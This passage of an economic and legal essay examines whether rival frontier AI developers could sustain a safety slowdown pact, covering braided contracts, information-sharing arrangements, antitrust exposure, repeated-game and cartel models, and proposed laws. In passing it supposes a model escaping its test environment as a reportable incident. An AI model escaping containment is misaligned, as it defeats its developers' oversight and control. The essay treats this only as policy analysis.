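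In Hadfield and Bozovic's model, a formal contract helps the parties agree on what counts as a breach, so each can respond to the same events in the same way even if no judge ever reads the document. Careful definitions would therefore be useful in a pact even without an adjudicator. Suppose a pact requires developers to report incidents and defines "incident" to include every case in which a model leaves its test environment. A developer that hears of an unreported escape then knows that its rival broke the pact, and the rival knows it too. Without the definition, one developer would see a breach where the other saw a minor technical fault.

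The interviews are good evidence of how companies use their documents, but weaker evidence that the documents make cooperation succeed, because well-run companies may have both better lawyers and better partners. Bozovic and Hadfield also have in mind networks with so many complex relationships that fewer can depend on long acquaintance. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few and know each other well, though they are not always on good terms.

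The law professor Matthew Jennejohn tests the theory on American defence procurement in *Braided Agreements and the New Frontiers of Relational Contract Theory* (2020). Jennejohn finds a form of braiding in "alpha contracting", in which the buyer and the contractor work out the terms of a contract together before they sign it, and contrasts this with the 1862 negotiations over the warship *Monitor*, which relied on reputation. This evidence widens the theory's range, but still concerns contracts between a buyer and a seller.

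His earlier article, *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, draws on a broad range of alliance agreements and is more critical. It calls braiding a provocative advance but questions whether the theory holds beyond the original case studies. That doubt is especially serious for a pact between rivals, because the companies in every case study supply, finance or buy from each other.

### What AI developers share

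Developers have made at least three arrangements to exchange safety information. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results in August. In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that his company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

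| Arrangement | What the developers share | What they keep back | Enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Ordinary commercial research | None in the public description |
| OpenAI and Anthropic tests (2025) | Access to public models with some safeguards relaxed, and test results | Weights, training methods, unreleased models | No continuing duty announced |
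| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (2026) | Not public | Not public | None announced |

On the public evidence, none of these is a braided contract. The Forum's agreement covers the right kind of information, but a member that says nothing about a dangerous capability faces no announced penalty, and its rivals may never find out. The 2025 tests come closest to joint review. Each company could compare the other's account of its models with what its own staff found, though only for products already on sale. A pact would need the exchange to continue and to include unreleased models.

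An episode from the same summer suggests that safety work can continue during a commercial dispute. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety evaluations. Since this was only a promise, Anthropic could have withdrawn that access too.

Lehane compared the 2026 collaboration with aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades. Kitson also mentions a bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would give developers a limited antitrust exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, but would not require them to share it.

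### Partners that can do without each other

Braiding depends on the partners coming to need each other. Rival developers may instead need each other less over time, because whatever each learns helps it compete alone. The invented figures below compare a company's gain from leaving and using what it has learned with its loss from no longer having a partner.

| Months of sharing | Supplier and customer | Rivals that share everything | Rivals that share only incident reports |
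|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gains 3, loses 1 | Gains 1, loses 3 | Gains 1, loses 3 |
| 3 | Gains 3, loses 3 | Gains 3, loses 3 | Gains 1, loses 3 |
| 12 | Gains 3, loses 12 | Gains 12, loses 3 | Gains 1, loses 3 |

The supplier and customer need a legal penalty of at least 2 in the first month and none from the third month on. A small penalty at the start is enough for them, which is how Gilson and colleagues think braided contracts should work. Rivals that share everything need no penalty in the first month but one of at least 9 after a year. Their legal penalty would have to be largest when each side had most to gain by leaving, and trust could not replace it.

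Sharing only incident and safety data would change this. A competitor gains little commercial advantage from a report on a past break-in, but future reports may help it prevent break-ins of its own. It would lose those reports by leaving the exchange, so the temptation to leave does not grow. The vulnerabilities and threats covered by the Forum's agreement fit this description fairly well.

Its third category, capabilities of concern, does not. A warning that a new model can plan a cyberattack unaided also reveals to rivals how far ahead its developer is. Some safety methods are commercially valuable too, since a better way of monitoring agents may let a competitor run more of them. Developers could send the details to a neutral body, which would pass on only the warning and the remedy. This would protect their secrets, but rivals would learn much less about each other's ability and good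 faith, and in a braided contract trust comes from that knowledge. The neutral body could make up some of the loss by grading each developer's candour twice a year, much as Deere grades its suppliers.

A developer might also stay in the exchange and read its rivals' reports while withholding its own. Embedded evaluators could detect this by comparing its internal incident log with what it had shared. If withholding a report saves the developer 2 and the evaluators catch one omission in four, the threat of exclusion from the exchange deters withholding only if the developer would lose at least 8. If the pact also fined developers 5 for each incident they reported, withholding a report would save 7, and the loss from exclusion would have to be at least 28. This is another reason for a pact not to penalise developers for the incidents they report.

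The drug contracts suggest terms for leaving a pact. Warner-Lambert could not leave and immediately start similar research alone. A pact could require a departing developer to keep reporting incidents for six months, and permanently ban it from using its rivals' safety data for anything else. *Lilly* suggests that a court might enforce such a ban. But Lilly had used identifiable carriers, whereas a developer could plausibly claim that its engineers had thought of the same training method themselves. The ban would therefore protect secret test questions and descriptions of attacks better than it would protect ideas.

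Developers could instead try to create the mutual need that they lack, for example by jointly staffing a safety institute. Gilson and colleagues report a warning from a lawyer who helped design a joint venture between a manufacturer and a computer services company. Idle employees of both companies asked to transfer to it because nobody there would notice their idleness, and managers used it to get rid of people whose new ideas irritated them. A pact could specify how many engineers each developer must send, but their quality would be as hard to prove as Stanadyne's attitude, so the pact could let the institute's director send back anyone unsuitable without giving a reason.

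## What changes when there are many developers and no court will enforce the pact?

A braided contract needs a court that will enforce the duty to share information. Rival developers in the United States may not have one, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and may make a pact to slow down illegal. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court held that courts should not order anyone to keep a promise if keeping it would itself break the antitrust laws. A developer that broke the pact by racing could argue in its defence that the pact was illegal. An arbitration award would probably meet the same objection when the winner asked a court to enforce it.

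### Why a slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause risks per se treatment because it is, in form, an agreement to restrict output.

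The pact might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction.

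The legal risk depends on how the pact works. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal promise to pause carries the most risk. The scheme is easier to defend if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

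This conflicts with the rest of the theory. Clear terms, notices, verification and penalties help developers prove a breach, but, as Felstead points out, they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the actual damage. Suppose the pact in the running example costs each developer's customers 3. Losing a lawsuit would then cost the developer 9. Since holding back is worth 10 and racing 5, the pact is worth signing only if the chance of losing is below about 56 per cent. With only single damages, the developer would keep 7 even if it was certain to lose, which is still more than the 5 from racing.

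In a proposed class action filed in California on 18 September 2026, consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of reducing the value of paid subscriptions by agreeing to a slowdown. They say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of the other three publicly agreed (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements formed an agreement and were not just four similar opinions. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case, but a judge refused in November (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026).

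### Which exemptions could help?

In September Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

Public reports up to early December 2026 show no exemption for a slowdown in force. The table lists the main proposals.

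| Proposal | Would it cover a slowdown? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Yes, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Outlines and bills |
| An amended National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Yes, if Congress allowed limits on output tied to specific risks | Felstead's suggestion |
| An exemption for sharing safety information | No | Senators have sought narrow versions |
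| New federal guidelines on collaboration | Partly, by saying when a pause gets the rule of reason | Public inquiry opened in February |
| A Justice Department review of one proposed pact | Partly, by stating how the department views that pact | Procedure available |

The research act already gives qualifying joint ventures the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes an amendment that would allow such restrictions when they demonstrably reduce risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured one of the narrower exemptions in the annual defence bill.

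Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, since the combination could protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered to meet any developer with a concern.

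These officials and the developers are partly talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 federal policy statement somewhat reassures companies that exchange technical information on cyber threats, but does not necessarily settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The information-sharing pacts in the previous section therefore carry much less antitrust risk than a cap on training runs.

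Guidance may be the most achievable of these proposals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. However, guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia have told the federal inquiry that they oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

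### False statements to customers and investors

Even if courts won't enforce the pact, people whom a developer has misled can still sue. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that in November a federal judge let customers pursue claims that Anthropic had misled them by advertising subscriptions with "5x or 20x more usage". The case isn't about safety, but a customer who bought a product because of a false safety claim might bring a similar one. The court would compare what the company said with what it did, without having to enforce any promise to a rival.

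Investors can also sue, now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay to the company's next model. If the delay had been invented, people who bought at the higher price might have a claim.

Such claims would enforce a pact only indirectly. Investors have to show a loss, and secret racing might raise a developer's share price until someone exposed it. A developer can also avoid making a firm promise. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Dropping them next year would not by itself make that statement false.

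### Restraint without a court

If no court will enforce the pact, developers can still make a self-enforcing agreement, which requires them only to observe a breach, not prove it. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the running example. Players who will race if they meet only once may hold back if they meet repeatedly.

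Suppose two developers play the game in every period, and each agrees to hold back until somebody races and to race forever afterwards. Let the *discount factor* δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A developer that always holds back gets 10 in every period, worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. One that races gets 14 now and 5 in every later period, worth 14 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

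δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − 5) = 4/9, or about 0.44.

If a temporary lead is so valuable that a lone racer gains 50 instead of 14, the discount factor must be at least 40/45, or about 0.89. It must be even higher if the rival takes longer to notice.

| Periods before the rival responds | Discount factor needed if a lone racer gets 14 | Discount factor needed if a lone racer gets 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
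| 3 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Ordinary impatience is unlikely to break the pact. If a period is three months and money earns 10 per cent a year, δ is about 0.98. But the developers must also consider the chance that the race ends before the next period, perhaps because one of them builds a system that nobody can catch up with. If past restraint makes no difference once the race ends, the pact can hold with a quarterly chance of up to 54 per cent when the prize is 14, but only up to about 9 per cent when the prize is 50.

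Two conditions are worse for the pact than any low discount factor, because they would lead even very patient developers to race. The first is that everyone knows which period is the last. Nobody then has a reason to hold back in that period, so restraint in the period before it earns nothing later, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the start. The second is that a single breach gives a developer a permanent lead, which leaves its rival with no way to punish it.

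Developers may therefore find restraint hardest when they consider it most urgent, just before a model that could decide the race.

### When each developer sees something different

In the calculation above, the developers eventually detect every breach and never mistake compliance for a breach. Edward Green and Robert Porter dropped this assumption in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, each firm in a cartel sees the market price but not the others' output. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or only that demand has fallen. To deter cheating, the firms have to start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, even though in equilibrium nobody has cheated. They return to cooperation after a fixed time.

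The developers' game works in a similar way. Suppose δ is 0.9, and an alarm that both can see goes off in 50 per cent of periods with a breach and 10 per cent of periods without one. If they respond to an alarm by racing forever, each can expect a payoff equivalent to about 7.6 a period. If they race for four periods and then return to the pact, which is just long enough to deter a breach, each can expect about 8.8. But if a period is a quarter, each false alarm then puts the public through a year of racing.

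More developers mean more false alarms. If each of five developers independently sets off a false alarm in 10 per cent of periods, at least one alarm goes off in 41 per cent of periods. A pact that ended at the first alarm would last about two and a half periods on average.

Enforcing the pact is even harder when signals are private, so that each developer sees different evidence. Suppose developer A hears from a former employee that B has started a forbidden training run, and A begins to race in response. C has heard nothing about B and sees only that A has broken the pact, so C punishes A. D may have heard both stories and believe neither. Unless the developers can agree on what happened, A can look like the first to cheat even if the rumour about B was accurate.

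Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2011) modelled a remedy in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*. Each firm knows only its own prices and sales. The firms report their sales to each other, and those that sold more than their share compensate those that sold less. A firm could pay less by underreporting its sales, but a lower reported total makes the cartel more likely to collapse, and that risk can be enough to keep firms honest. The model fits several real cartels, including those in citric acid, lysine and vitamins.

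The payments also avoid the harm that racing, as a punishment, does to every developer that complied. A developer that had used more than its share of training compute could instead pay the others. To check the developers' reports, the group would need an independent estimate of total use, and outside measurements of data-centre capacity provide only a rough one. Copying a price-fixing cartel's methods would also weaken the developers' position in an antitrust case.

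### What cartels show about endurance

Cartels are the best-documented case of competitors that restrain themselves without a court. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many fail within a year and others survive for a decade or more.

Research on cartels has found that cheating and poor monitoring end some of them, but new competitors and disagreements over how to adjust to changing conditions are bigger problems. Successful cartels built organisations to handle both. They also monitored their members in several ways at once, for example by collecting sales figures through trade associations or selling through a joint agency.

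An average life of five years would mean a 5 per cent chance of collapse each quarter, if the risk were constant. In the running example, where δ is 0.98 before this risk is included, developers could then resist even a prize of 50 if their rivals noticed a breach within one quarter, but not if noticing took two.

This comparison is rough and may make a safety pact look more workable than it is. A cartel's members earn more money by keeping to the agreement, while a developer that slows down may give up revenue for a safety benefit that it shares with everyone. Most cartels also sell standard goods whose output is easy to count. On the other hand, many of the cartels had to hide from the authorities, which made monitoring harder, while developers with a legal exemption could employ auditors openly.

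### Companies outside the pact, and people outside the industry

New competitors can undermine a pact among a few leading developers, because a company that stays out can catch up while the members hold back. Suppose each such company reduces every member's payoff from restraint by 3 and changes nothing else. With one outsider, that payoff falls from 10 to 7, and the discount factor needed to sustain the pact rises from 0.44 to 0.78. With two outsiders, members get 4 from restraint, less than the 5 they get from racing, so the pact isn't worth keeping at any discount factor.

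The members could try to block outsiders, as successful cartels often did. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, suspects the leading companies of using safety to shape the rules in their favour. An exemption that let them slow down and exclude others would confirm his suspicion. A pact could instead let any developer join on the same terms and apply its limits only to companies near the frontier.

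Most of the people an AI accident would harm are not parties to the pact. A self-enforcing agreement can last only if each developer prefers it to racing, so its terms will reflect what the developers stand to lose. If a strict pact gave each developer 4 and a weak one gave it 10, only the weak one could last, even if the strict one prevented a disaster that would do 1,000 in harm to the public. The developers might also like a slowdown for reasons that harm the public, such as weaker price competition.

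### Can better formal terms weaken trust?

George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1994) studied combinations of enforceable terms and trust in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. In their model, a firm bases part of a worker's bonus on an objective measure, which a court can verify, and part on its judgement of the worker's contribution, which a court can't verify. The firm pays the second part only to keep the worker's trust.

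The two kinds of pay can support each other, and sometimes a combination works when neither would alone. But if the objective measure becomes good enough, the informal bonus can fail. A firm that doesn't pay a promised bonus can fall back on the formal contract alone, and if that is nearly as profitable, the loss of trust is too small a punishment to deter it.

Both effects can occur in the developers' game. Suppose that an enforceable cap on training runs stays in force after a breach of trust, and that the informal part of the pact covers care that nobody can verify. The cap may reduce what a lone cheat can gain. It may also leave the developers better off after a breach, because they no longer fall back into an unlimited race.

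| Effect of the cap | Lone cheat gets | Each gets after trust fails | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 14 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Less to gain by cheating | 12 | 5 | 0.29 |
| A milder race afterwards | 14 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Both | 12 | 8 | 0.50 |

Together, the two effects make the informal part slightly harder to sustain than it would be with no cap. The cap may still be worth having, since 8 is a much better fallback than 5. But developers should expect to lose some voluntary cooperation when they add a formal term, and should choose terms that mainly make cheating less profitable.

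### Why an incomplete treaty can attract more members

Climate treaties involve many countries, each with strong reasons to stay out, and no world court can compel them to join. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016) modelled countries that both pollute and invest in clean technology. They found that a treaty covering both emissions and investment may attract fewer members than one covering only emissions.

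If a climate treaty covers both emissions and investment in technology, its members invest efficiently even when few countries join. A country that stays out therefore enjoys the treaty's benefits without taking on its obligations, and most countries stay out. If the treaty cannot cover investment, its members invest less as it nears its end, because a country with good technology can expect the others to demand deeper cuts from it in the next round. A long treaty postpones this problem. But when too few countries have joined, the members prefer a short treaty so that they can soon negotiate again with those that stayed out. A country that stays out therefore causes a short treaty with low investment, and it has a reason to join because this harms it too.

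A pact on AI could use the same logic, though this is an inference. The pact might cap training runs and leave safety research to each developer. It would last five years if all the main developers joined, but if one refused, the rest would sign for only six months. Suppose a developer's payoff would be 10 inside a five-year pact and 14 outside it. The developer would stay out if the others would sign for five years anyway. But if its refusal led to a six-month pact, and it expected the race to resume afterwards, its average payoff might fall to 8, and it would do better to join.

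The threat is credible only if the others would prefer the short pact to a five-year one once somebody has refused. The model also assumes that countries can commit themselves to the emissions they have agreed on. Developers would likewise have to commit themselves to what they agreed on training runs, but no court would enforce that commitment.

### Replacing the pact with a law

A statute could avoid most of these difficulties, at least within one country. It would bind companies that refused to sign, protect people who have no say in a pact, and give an agency the power to inspect. Felstead adds that it would largely remove the antitrust problem.

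Amodei proposes five principles for such a law.

- Developers would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help to build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
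- Regulators would stop models from passing certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match.

He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, has a narrower aim. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a bill that would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations, and would replace state laws on frontier safety. In September its sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November.

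A law doesn't make unverifiable facts verifiable. According to Diario TI, Amodei suggests no values for the capability thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. The agency would also have to decide whether safety had improved enough, which is as hard for a regulator as for an arbitrator. The agency would have better access to the evidence, but a developer could challenge its judgement in court.

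The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would rather limit the computing power that developers use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the group welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. In the group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The model puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

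The deeper disagreement is about time. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic law would not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also favours coordination with China, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Other critics go further than Lifland. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

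An American law might allow enough time for the necessary safety work if that work took one year and the US led China by two. If the work took five years, China would need a similar law. No court could compel either government to comply, so each would have to believe that the other could detect a breach in time and would respond to it. The discount factors in the running example would then apply to two states, and the prize for racing might be well above 50.
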